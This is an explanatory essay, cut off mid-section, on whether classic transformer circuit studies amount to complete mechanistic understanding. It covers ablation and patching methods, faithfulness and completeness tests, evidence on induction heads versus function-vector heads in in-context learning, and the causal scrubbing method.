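# Do the classic transformer circuit studies amount to complete mechanistic understanding?

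## What a circuit is and what a complete explanation would require

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithms inside trained neural networks. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs are right often enough, and the algorithms it produces are encoded in those weights. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares working them out to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read. Researchers usually study one behaviour at a time. They look for the components and connections that produce it, and call that subset of the network a circuit.

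The standard examples are four early studies of the transformer, the architecture behind GPT and most other language models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) examines 34 transformers of many sizes for "induction heads", components that continue a repeated pattern by raising the probability of B after A B … A. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traces how GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification (IOI). *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins et al., 2022) studies Othello-GPT, an eight-layer model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, and looks inside it for a representation of the board. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*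 (Nanda, Chan et al., 2023) analyzes the algorithm learned by a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113.

The four papers differ in how complete an explanation they claim. Nanda and colleagues write that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm. Wang and colleagues say that their tests point to gaps in their account. Olsson and colleagues' broadest hypothesis is that induction heads account for most in-context learning (the fall in a model's prediction error as it gets more text to go on) in large models, and they call their evidence for it preliminary and indirect. Li and colleagues argue that a board representation exists and affects the output, which is less than a full account of the computation.

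Philosophers of science expect a mechanistic explanation to identify the parts of a system, what the parts do, and how their organisation gives rise to the phenomenon (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*). Such an explanation also indicates what would happen if somebody interfered with a part. A complete list of the matrix multiplications in a language model would be accurate but would fail this standard, since it only redescribes the network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) goes further and requires a continuous causal chain from input to output "without any unexplained gaps". That is probably too strict to use as a pass mark, but it helps locate where an explanation stops.

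### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens. In GPT-2, these are words and pieces of words; in the addition network, they are the numbers 0 to 112 and an equals sign; in Othello-GPT, they are the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (128 in the addition network and 512 in Othello-GPT).

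Each position in the sequence then has its own running vector, the residual stream. It starts out as the embedding plus some information about position, and every layer adds to it:

stream after layer *i* = stream after layer *i* − 1 + attention output + MLP output

Researchers say that components "read from" and "write to" the stream, meaning that they multiply it by a matrix and add the result back. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. Because the final vector is a sum, researchers can isolate what each component added to it.

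Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream. It then takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at that position and at each earlier one, which gives a score for each pair. The head turns these scores into weights that add up to one, averages the values with those weights, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the stream at the current position. The queries and keys therefore determine where the information comes from, while the values determine what gets copied. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable, so researchers can study each one on its own in the weights.

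In the text "The Colosseum is in", a head at the last word might have a query that matches the key at "Colosseum" and copy over a value carrying the information that this landmark is in Rome. A head in a later layer can use what an earlier head wrote to form its own queries, keys or values, which makes mechanisms with several steps possible. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so 144 heads could take part in such a mechanism.

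The MLP (multilayer perceptron) in each layer is a set of neurons that transforms the vector at each position separately and moves nothing between positions. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their analysis and say they had much less success understanding them. Wang and colleagues also intervened only on attention heads. Much early circuit work therefore explains more about how information moves between positions than about how it is transformed at each one.

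At the end, an unembedding matrix turns the last vector into logits, one score for every possible next token, and softmax converts these into probabilities. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better. Circuit studies often use the logit difference instead, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the main wrong answer, say "Rome" minus "Paris". A logit difference of 3 means the model gives "Rome" about 20 times the probability of "Paris" (e³ ≈ 20).

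### Removing a component, and what to put in its place

Researchers use ablation to test whether an attention head matters for predicting "Rome" after "The Colosseum is in". They run the model on that prompt, replace the head's output, let the later layers recompute, and look at the logits. There are three common choices for the replacement output.

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a set of sentences, such as sentences of the form "The [landmark] is in". Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on one other sentence, such as "The Louvre is in". If the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" collapses after this last replacement, the head's original output carried information that distinguishes the two sentences.

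Patching is the general name for inserting an activation from one run into another, and resample ablation is one case of it. The swap also works in the opposite direction. We can run the model on "The Louvre is in", insert the head's output from the Colosseum sentence, and see whether "Rome" comes back. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions support different conclusions. Breaking the answer shows that a component is necessary for it, while restoring the answer shows that the component is sufficient, given everything else in that run, and neither finding implies the other. The choice of the second sentence also matters. With "Il Colosseo è dentro" as the source, patching would locate the parts of the model that track the language of the prompt, and might miss the parts that encode where the Colosseum is.

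The replacement value matters for two reasons. First, a bad value can break the network in ways that have nothing to do with the missing information. Zero is an arbitrary number, and Wang and colleagues point out that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset. But if a head writes +1 on half of all sentences and −1 on the other half, its mean is 0, a value it never produces. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites a similar argument for resampling, which is that both zeros and means push the model too far from activations that can really occur. Second, ablating with the mean is a different operation from resampling many times and averaging the results. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation uses the average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of different activations. In a non-linear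 network, the two can give different results.

The other reason is that the replacement value partly determines what the circuit has to explain. Mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen sentences. If every sentence has the form "The [landmark] is in", all of them call for a place name next, so that information survives the ablation. Zero ablation deletes it too. A circuit that looks complete under mean ablation may therefore contain none of the components that make the model output a place name.

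Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, demonstrate this on a tiny transformer whose algorithm they know in advance because a program called Tracr compiled it into the weights. The network computes the proportion of characters so far that are an "x". One of its connections carries nothing useful except the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation, which removes the position information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it intact. Both results are correct, because the two ablations test different tasks, and only the first includes working out positions. A faithfulness percentage therefore means little without its ablation method. They also compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two matched on every choice, including whether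 to ablate whole components or single connections, and at which token positions.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit, which are still in use. Let M be the whole model and C the circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference over the chosen set of prompts when the circuit runs alone, with everything outside it ablated. F(M) is the same average for the intact model.

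A circuit is faithful if the gap

|F(M) − F(C)|

is small. The size of this gap depends on the scale of the logits, so later papers usually normalise it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use

(F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

where F(∅) is the score with every component ablated. If the intact model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the empty circuit 1, the gap is 1 and the normalised faithfulness is (3 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 67%. Simply dividing 3 by 4 would give 75%, and would credit the circuit with performance that remains when nothing is left of it. The normalised score can exceed 100%, since some of the ablated components may have been working against the right answer. (The loss-recovered score that goes with causal scrubbing, a stricter test, has the same shape with loss in place of the logit difference.)

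Both formulas compare averages, so errors on individual prompts can cancel out. A circuit that doubles the model's logit difference on half the prompts and produces none on the rest counts as perfectly faithful. Miller and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the worst case as well as the average. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that even agreement on a single prompt gives very little evidence that the circuit and the model run similar algorithms. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) shows that, of two circuits of equal size, the one with the better faithfulness score can reproduce the model's behaviour less well on new prompts. The paper attributes this to ablation, which gives the remaining components inputs unlike those in the intact model and so changes what they compute.

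A circuit can match the full model's score and still be incomplete, as Wang and colleagues show with a toy case. Suppose a model contains two identical chains of components, C₁ and C₂, which run in parallel and feed into an OR, so the answer is right if at least one chain works. The logit difference is 4 with at least one chain intact and 0 with neither. If a researcher finds C₁ and ablates everything else, F(C₁) and F(M) are both 4, so the gap is zero. But the explanation omits half of the machinery, and anyone relying on it would wrongly predict that knocking out C₁ destroys the behaviour. C₂ would still produce the right answer, and the score would stay at 4.

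Completeness is the test that catches this. For every subset K of the circuit, remove K from the circuit and from the full model, and compare:

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

This is the incompleteness score, and in a complete circuit it is small for every K. In the toy case, if K is all of C₁, the circuit minus K is empty and scores 0, while the model minus K still has C₂ and scores 4. The incompleteness score is therefore 4, the maximum possible.

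The ordinary search for circuits can also fail on this example. Ablating any one component of either chain doesn't change the output, because the other chain still produces it, so a researcher who removes components one at a time could conclude that none of them matters. Patching in the restoring direction does find them. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads in real models, which take over once other heads are gone, as OR gates of this kind.

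Completeness is hard to test because it must hold for every subset of a circuit's components. A circuit of 26 components has about 67 million subsets, and each one requires its own runs over the prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls completeness the closest available proxy for a match between algorithms, but computationally intractable. In practice, researchers test a sample of subsets, which can show that a circuit is incomplete but can hardly ever prove that it is complete.

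Some recent papers use "completeness" for a test that takes less compute. Arora and colleagues ablate the circuit, keep the rest of the model, and check that the normalised score falls to 0; *Sparse Transformer* (2026) does much the same with zero ablation. Up to normalisation, this is the incompleteness score for a single subset, where K is the whole circuit. The test would expose the missing chain in the OR example, but it could miss, for instance, a backup component outside the circuit that depends on an early component inside it. Removing the whole circuit also cuts off the backup's input, so the score falls to 0 and the backup stays hidden. Removing only the component that it backs up would reveal it. Below, "completeness" means the version of Wang and colleagues, which covers all subsets.

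Minimality guards against the opposite fault, a circuit with idle parts. For each component v in the circuit, there should be some subset K of the other components such that

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. In words: with K already gone, removing v as well makes a real difference. The OR example explains why K is there. In the full circuit of both chains, removing one component of C₁ changes nothing. Remove C₂ first, and the same component becomes indispensable.

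A circuit can pass this test without being the smallest possible one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four notions of minimality and illustrates them with a small logic circuit in which pairs of components cancel out. Each component in a pair looks necessary because removing it alone makes the output wrong, but the output stays correct if both are removed.

### Four ways to fall short

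These tests cover part of what a complete explanation would need. An account of a circuit can fall short in four ways.

A circuit may cover only a few of the relevant inputs. F is an average over a chosen set of prompts, and Heimersheim and Nanda say that patching supports no claims about behaviour outside that set. For the IOI task, Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates. Names appear in many other settings, so a circuit that is exactly right for the templates might be a small part of how GPT-2 small handles names, or might behave differently elsewhere. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) treats this as a second sense of completeness and tests whether components still perform their function on prompts that weren't used to select them. Deciding which inputs belong to the behaviour requires ordinary testing of the model's outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability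 Needs Philosophy* (2025) criticises the habit of opposing "inner" mechanisms to behaviour on these grounds, since behavioural studies identify the facts that a mechanism has to explain.

An account may also reproduce only part of the model's performance on the inputs it covers. Faithfulness measures this, with the caveats above about averages and ablation values. How much a shortfall matters depends on how it is spread across prompts. When a circuit recovers 90% of the performance, the explanation is roughly right if the missing 10% is a little noise on every prompt, but it omits a second mechanism if the circuit fails completely on one prompt in ten.

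The third failure is to omit parts that matter under intervention, such as C₂ in the OR example. On Millière and Buckner's account, the point of a mechanistic explanation is to let people predict what happens when they change something. An explanation can leave out C₂ if its only purpose is to predict outputs while C₁ is untouched, but somebody who wants to remove a behaviour from a model needs to know about every part that can produce it.

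Finally, an account can name a component without explaining what it computes, and none of the three tests detects this. F(C) depends only on which components stay in the circuit, so swapping all the labels in a circuit diagram would leave every score unchanged. The whole network is also a perfectly faithful and complete circuit of itself. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes the usual procedure as "where-then-what", which means finding the components first and then interpreting them. Its experiments found several circuits that reproduce one behaviour, and several interpretations that fit one circuit. The interpretation therefore needs its own evidence, such as a check that a head said to copy names raises the logit of whatever name it attends to, or a derivation of the head's behaviour from its weights.

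Representations raise the same problem. Li and colleagues looked for the Othello board with probes, small classifiers trained to read a property (here, whether a square is empty, black or white) from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where good enough equipment might recover the word from the ripples even though the word has no function in the pond. Li and colleagues therefore also edited the activations and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match the edited board. Such an edit can show that the board representation affects the output, but neither probes nor edits of this kind explain how the earlier layers compute the board from a list of moves.

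## How induction heads work and how much in-context learning they explain

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on a sequence of random tokens that appears twice in a row. During the second copy, an induction head attends from each token to the one that followed it in the first copy (prefix matching), and it raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

The narrow claim about induction heads is that they exist, that they copy repeated patterns, and that researchers know how they do it in small models. This has held up fairly well, although causal scrubbing later exposed gaps in the simple account even for a two-layer model. The broad claim is that these heads, or heads with a similar mechanism, are responsible for most in-context learning in large models. That claim looks much weaker now than it did in 2022.

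### How two heads complete a pattern

The opening of the first *Harry Potter* book, one of Olsson and colleagues' test passages, mentions "The Dursleys" several times. Their models read the phrase as four tokens: "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". Suppose a model has just read "urs" in the second mention. It could predict "leys" by finding what followed "urs" the first time. But a head finds positions by comparing a query with keys, and the embedding of "leys" contains no information about which token came before it. Two heads in different layers get around this:

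1. At the first "leys", a previous-token head attends one position back and adds the identity of "urs" to the residual stream. The stream at that position now encodes both the current token ("leys") and the one before it ("urs").
2. At the second "urs", an induction head in a later layer forms a query from the current token. Its key at the first "leys" draws on what the previous-token head wrote there, so query and key match, and the head attends to "leys".
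3. The induction head's value at that position carries the identity of "leys", and its output raises the logit of "leys" as the next token.

The same steps can be written as matrix products. Let xᵢ be the residual stream at the current position *i*, as a row of numbers, and xⱼ the stream at an earlier position *j*. A head's attention score for this pair is

score(i, j) = xᵢ W_QK xⱼᵀ / √d

where W_QK is the product of the head's query and key matrices and d is the length of its query vector. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights aᵢⱼ, and the head adds

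Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_OV

to the stream at position *i*, where W_OV is the product of its value and output matrices.

Now let e(t) be the embedding of token t, and let P be the W_OV matrix of the previous-token head. If that head attends only to the position just before, the stream at *j* contains e(tⱼ) + e(tⱼ₋₁)P. Substituting this into the induction head's score gives, among other terms,

e(tᵢ) W_QK Pᵀ e(tⱼ₋₁)ᵀ / √d

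This term compares the current token with the token before position *j*. It doesn't include the token at *j*, so the head can find "leys" without a query that specifies "leys". Copying depends on a separate product, e(tⱼ) W_OV U, where U is the unembedding matrix. This product gives the change in every token's logit when the head attends fully to tⱼ.

In small models without MLPs, researchers can compute both products for the whole vocabulary at once, which gives two square matrices. Olsson and colleagues check whether the eigenvalues of these matrices are positive. A matrix's eigenvalues add up to the sum of its diagonal, so positive eigenvalues indicate that tokens tend to match themselves in the first matrix and promote themselves in the second. All the induction heads in the small attention-only models they had studied earlier fit this pattern.

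Suppose, as an invented example, that the score for the first "leys" is 4 and the scores for nine other positions are 0. The head then puts e⁴/(e⁴ + 9), or about 86%, of its attention on "leys". If full attention would raise the logit of "leys" by 5, the head raises it by about 4.3. This multiplies the odds of "leys" by roughly 70 if the other positions contribute nothing.

The mechanism also predicts mistakes. In the same passage, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" first appears. An induction head should wrongly promote "D", the start of "Dursley", there, and Olsson and colleagues find that their model gets worse at predicting this token as induction heads form during training. This is decent evidence for the account, since a general improvement in language modelling wouldn't make that prediction worse.

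The random-token definition doesn't specify which mechanism a head uses, however. Olsson and colleagues report signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head at the second "urs" attends to the first "urs" and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one to find "leys". They also say they cannot reverse-engineer induction heads in models with MLPs. In larger models, then, "induction head" usually means a head that scores highly on a behavioural test.

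### The 2022 case for the broad claim

The broad hypothesis relies on looser matching. Olsson and colleagues propose that some heads complete the sequence A\* B\* … A with B, where A\* and B\* are similar to A and B but not identical. For instance, A and A\* might be the same word in English and French. If many heads did this, induction could account for much more than repetition.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. In models with at least two layers, the size of this gap grows from less than 0.15 nats (units of loss using the natural logarithm) to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stays about constant. A gap of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct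 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads form in the same period, which the paper calls a phase change, and the training loss has a visible bump. In one-layer models, which have no earlier layer to supply a previous-token head, induction heads don't form and the gap doesn't grow in this way.

Co-occurrence alone could have another cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head blend the key at a position with the key at the position before:

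new kⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Here α is a number learned for each head, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. This gives the head information about the previous token without relying on an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change develop in-context learning, and larger models develop it sooner than they do without it.

The strongest evidence comes from ablations in small attention-only models, where removing induction heads eliminates almost all of the in-context learning that the score measures. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models. For those, they offer examples of individual heads, an argument that the known mechanism could generalise to abstract features, and the similarity between the training curves of small and large models. The table gives their own grades for each line of evidence for the claim that induction heads account for most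 in-context learning.

| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablating the heads | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |
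| Examples of abstract behaviour | None | None | Plausibility |
| Mechanism worked out from weights | Weak, mechanistic | None | None |
| Extrapolation from small models | None | None | Analogy |

Some heads show strikingly abstract behaviour. In a 13-billion-parameter model, one head that copies random sequences also tracks a sentence across translations. As the model reads the German version, the head attends to the English or French word whose meaning comes next. Another head works on lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, this head puts about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier positions. However, these are a few selected heads, and Olsson and colleagues call the examples anecdotal.

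"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also raises what seems the most serious objection to its training evidence. The phase change could be the point at which a model first learns to make heads in one layer build on heads in another. Induction heads need that ability, but so would other mechanisms, which might contribute more to in-context learning in a large model. The architecture experiment doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that induction is enough to produce a large improvement. The mechanisms may also change after the phase change, even though the in-context learning score stays constant. The model's loss on the 50th token keeps falling, so keeping the loss on the 500th token lower by the same amount may require new mechanisms.

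### Ablations in larger models

"In-context learning" also commonly means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt (few-shot learning), and most later work uses the term this way. For example, a model might see "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" and have to answer "Cairo".

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, supplied some of the missing ablations. They ranked the attention heads of two open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, by prefix matching and mean-ablated the top 1% or 3%, using averages over ordinary English text. One task is to label letter sequences "Foo" if they repeat, as in X H X H, and "Bar" otherwise. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B gets 91.3% right. Removing the top 1% of heads, about ten out of 1,024, lowers this to 59.7% (guessing would give 50%), while removing the same number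 of random heads from the same layers lowers it only to 85.9%. The drop of 31.6 percentage points is the largest for a 1% ablation, and the largest for a 3% ablation is 39.8 points.

The damage varies a lot between tasks and models. On the same letter task, InternLM2-20B's score falls from 88.1% to 73.4% after a 1% ablation. When Llama-3-8B classifies word pairs (fruit and animal against furniture and profession) from ten examples, its score falls only 3.2 points after a 1% ablation but 30 points after a 3% ablation. On a dataset of subjective and objective sentences, the 1% ablation removes 63.8% of what Llama-3-8B gains from examples, while ablating random heads removes 11.8%.

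Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens. Accuracy on the Llama letter task fell to 65.3%, close to the result of removing the heads entirely. This makes it more likely that the model relies on induction-style attention rather than some unrelated function of the same heads. They acknowledge, though, that the importance of these heads doesn't rule out a role for other mechanisms.

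Another candidate is the function-vector head, which writes a compact representation of the task itself, such as "give the capital". To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) average each head's output over prompts that demonstrate a task in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* They then shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer show the task, and replace the head's output with its average. The head's score is how much this raises the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. In most of the models they studied, adding the combined output of the top-scoring heads while the model processes a shuffled prompt restores most of the lost accuracy.

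Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads on each measure. The two sets don't overlap in seven of the models, and they overlap by 5 to 15% in the others. But the scores are correlated, and a top induction head usually ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile as a function-vector head, and vice versa. Ablating heads with high induction scores can therefore damage few-shot learning by also removing function-vector heads.

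So they repeated the ablations, this time leaving the top 2% of heads of the other type intact. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads now hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the induction heads still did serious harm. The gap widens with model size. In the smallest model the two types matter about equally, so results from small models may be misleading here.

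This is strong evidence against the broad claim if in-context learning means few-shot accuracy. The comparison is a little uneven, because the procedure selects function-vector heads for their effect on few-shot answers and induction heads for their attention on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt reduce this problem by testing on different tasks from those used for selection. They find the reverse pattern on Olsson and colleagues' measure, the loss gap between early and late tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads changes that gap more than ablating function-vector heads does, although the difference shrinks as models grow. The two groups were partly explaining different things that they both called in-context learning.

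Crosbie and Shutova also measured few-shot accuracy, so their results are harder to reconcile with this. They didn't control for function-vector scores, which could explain some of the damage. The prompts in their letter and word tasks also repeat the possible answers, "Foo" and "Bar", many times. A head that finds a similar example and copies its label would solve these tasks, but it couldn't produce "Cairo" in the capitals example. Induction may well be essential for tasks whose answers appear in the prompt and fairly unimportant for tasks like the capitals one.

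Function-vector heads don't fully explain in-context learning either. The patching test identifies which heads carry a task representation and shows that the representation works when inserted elsewhere. The test doesn't explain how the model derives "give the capital" from two examples, or how later layers use it to retrieve "Cairo".

### When the heads carry a function instead of a token

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) traces more of these steps and unexpectedly finds the circuit structure of induction in an arithmetic task. The study gave models prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", where the pattern calls for 7. An ordinary induction head can't produce this answer because no 7 appears in the prompt for it to copy. The model has to work out the sum and then add one.

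Ye and colleagues used patching to trace the "+1" to three groups of heads in Google's Gemma-2 9B. At the wrong answer in each example, such as the 3 in "1+1=3", previous-token heads attend to the equals sign just before it, where the model has already computed a tentative answer of 2. They think these heads register the mismatch between 2 and 3. At the final equals sign, "function induction" heads attend back to the earlier answers and write the +1. Heads in the last two layers then seem to combine this with other information. The first two groups connect in the same way as the pair that completes "Dursleys", but they pass on an operation instead of a token.

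Given 16 examples of off-by-one addition, Gemma-2 9B answered 86% of the problems correctly. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with the same heads' outputs on ordinary addition, accuracy fell to 0% and the model gave the normal sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

They also added the heads' outputs to unrelated prompts such as "2=2, 3=", where the natural answer is 3, to see what each head contributes. One head promotes x + 1, another suppresses x − 1, a third promotes digits greater than x and a fourth suppresses x. Nine heads together implement the +1. The original six heads also matter for other shifting tasks, including a cipher that moves letters along the alphabet and multiple-choice questions where every answer moves down by one letter.

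This supports the idea that a mechanism similar to induction can do more than copy, but it is weaker evidence that induction heads drive most in-context learning. All the tasks involve shifts, and Ye and colleagues say they aren't claiming a universal mechanism for every function. Their circuit doesn't fully pass the tests for faithfulness and completeness, and they left the role of the MLPs to future work. How the heads relate to function vectors is also unsettled. The heads carry something very like a task representation, but in Llama-2 7B they sit in layers 29 to 31, and none of them is among the function-vector heads identified earlier, which all come before layer 20.

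### Training models to copy more or less

Ablation removes heads from a finished model, so it can't show whether the model needed them to learn everything else. Yin and Steinhardt found reasons to suspect that it might have. In Pythia, a family of open models with saved training checkpoints, induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads begin with high induction scores, which then decline. No head makes the opposite change. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, and suggest testing this by removing induction heads during training.

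Two training experiments bear on the conjecture. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) encouraged copying by mixing short exercises into the training text, each with 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 again. Their models had between 0.13 and 1 billion parameters. Induction heads became more active, but few-shot performance hardly changed. At a billion parameters and with equal compute, the best mixture scored 24.3 on standard benchmarks, compared with 24.2 for ordinary training. The model with ordinary training did best on simple tasks such as choosing or transforming words.

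Ablating the strongest induction heads still hurt these models more than ablating random heads, and the relative drop was largest in the models trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz conclude that the extra heads were mostly redundant. Their result shows that a head's high induction score is a poor guide to how much the model relies on it. But the result can't show what happens without induction, because ordinary text already teaches models to copy.

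Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, discouraged copying during training. Their method, Hapax, skips the training signal for any token that an induction head could have predicted. If "urs leys" has already appeared in the text, the model isn't trained to predict "leys" after a later "urs". In training a one-billion-parameter model, Hapax skipped 31.7% of tokens. By the end of training, the model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower, in relative terms, than a normally trained model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever exceeded a prefix-matching score of 80%, compared with 12 in the normal model. Skipping the same number of random tokens had almost no effect on copying over the first 5,000 steps, so training on fewer tokens doesn't explain the result.

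The Hapax model could still learn from examples. On 34 tasks that call for an answer beyond copying, such as translation or naming capitals, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. Some prompts for these tasks happen to contain the right answer as the label of another example, so a model can answer correctly by copying. When Şahin and colleagues excluded such examples, the Hapax model scored 22.1% and the normal model only 15.1%. The normal model's score fell most on three sentence-level tasks, from 39.2% to 4.7%, because much of its apparent few-shot ability there had come from repeating labels.

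Function-vector heads still developed under Hapax and remained important for the tasks. This counts against a strong version of Yin and Steinhardt's conjecture, that models need the usual burst of induction heads before they can form function-vector heads. A weaker version is still consistent with the result: induction helps function-vector heads form in ordinary training, but they can also form in other ways.

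The experiment also changes how to interpret the phase change that Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022. The normal model shows the same sudden improvement in the gap between early and late tokens, but the Hapax model doesn't. When Şahin and colleagues measured the gap only on tokens that copying can't predict, the sudden improvement disappeared from the normal model too. Olsson and colleagues' score therefore seems to have mainly tracked how models learn to copy repeated tokens, which are common enough in natural text to dominate the average. Induction heads probably do explain much of that score, but it is a poor measure of the abilities that people usually mean by in-context learning.

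Hapax reduces induction without eliminating it, so the remaining copying may have helped. A stricter version that also skips tokens resembling earlier ones cut repetition accuracy by 89%. That model did worse than the normal one on 17 of the 24 tasks with a significant difference, but better on 16 of 26 when the prompts excluded the correct answer. The stricter rule skips more than half of all tokens, and Şahin and colleagues warn that this may remove useful training signal unrelated to copying. Absolute accuracy is also low throughout, at 4 to 6% for translation, and the main comparison uses only one training run of each kind. Şahin and colleagues saw similar trends in two further runs and at 2.8 billion parameters, which is still small for a language model.

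## What causal scrubbing found missing in the induction account

Ablating an induction head shows that the head matters, but not that it works the way the two-step account describes. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a way to test the account itself. The researchers applied it to a two-layer transformer without MLPs, which is about the simplest model that can form induction heads. The two-step account explained only 35% of what the heads contribute in that model, while a more complicated version explained 89%. The researchers later accepted that these percentages are harder to interpret than they look.

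### How the test works

In causal scrubbing, researchers first write down a hypothesis about which parts of a model matter for a behaviour, which input feature each part represents, and how the parts connect. They then swap activations in every way that would be harmless if the hypothesis were true, and check whether the model still performs as well.

Redwood Research illustrates this with a network that takes three numbers and predicts whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two results, and C is irrelevant. The test goes as follows:

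1. Pick an input, such as (5, 6, 7), and keep its correct answer for computing the loss.
2. Work backwards from the output. For each component that the hypothesis includes, take the activation from a random input on which the component's feature has the same value. A's activation can come from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3.
3. For everything supposedly irrelevant, take the activation from any random input. This applies to C, and also to the second and third numbers wherever they feed into A.
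4. Run the model with all of these swaps in place at once and record the loss.
5. Repeat this for many inputs and compare the average loss with the intact model's.

A component can feed several others, so the procedure treats each path through the network separately. One later head might receive a component's real output while another receives its output on an unrelated text. The number of swaps grows quickly, and in the worst case the computation required is exponential in the size of the hypothesis.

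Each swap is a resample ablation, so C's output keeps its usual size and spread, losing only its link to the current input. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits causal scrubbing with making resample ablation a common alternative to mean ablation.

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues note in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* that ordinary ablations are poorly suited to testing claims about what information each component processes. Causal scrubbing can test such claims. For example, if component A actually checked whether the first number was even, replacing its activation on an input starting with 5 with its activation on one starting with 8 would often change the network's answer.

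The usual score is

loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − model loss)

The baseline is the loss under the claim that the parts in question carry no relevant information. A hypothesis scores 0% if the scrubbed model's loss matches this baseline and 100% if it matches the intact model's loss. The score can fall below 0%, because scrubbing with a partly correct hypothesis can make the model confidently wrong, which raises its loss above the baseline. It can also exceed 100%, for the same reason that normalised faithfulness can. The score therefore compares losses and doesn't measure the fraction of the mechanism that the hypothesis explains.

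### The textbook account, one claim at a time

The model in the induction experiment has two attention layers with eight heads each. It uses positional information only in queries and keys, so this information never enters the residual stream. That largely rules out the position-copying mechanism that Olsson and colleagues suspected in GPT-2, and should make the model a favourable case for the textbook account. The researchers used attention patterns to identify one previous-token head in the first layer and two induction heads in the second.

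They ran the model on web text and measured the loss only after certain tokens, chosen because predicting whatever followed the token last time tends to work better than guessing from the current token alone. The selection didn't depend on whether induction gave the right answer in a particular passage, so achieving a low loss also required using induction at the right times.

The intact model's loss on these tokens is 0.160. The loss rises to 0.213 if the two induction heads process an unrelated text while the rest of the model processes the real one. This gap of 0.053 means that the intact model assigns about 5% more probability to the correct next token, on a geometric average. The percentages below are shares of this gap.

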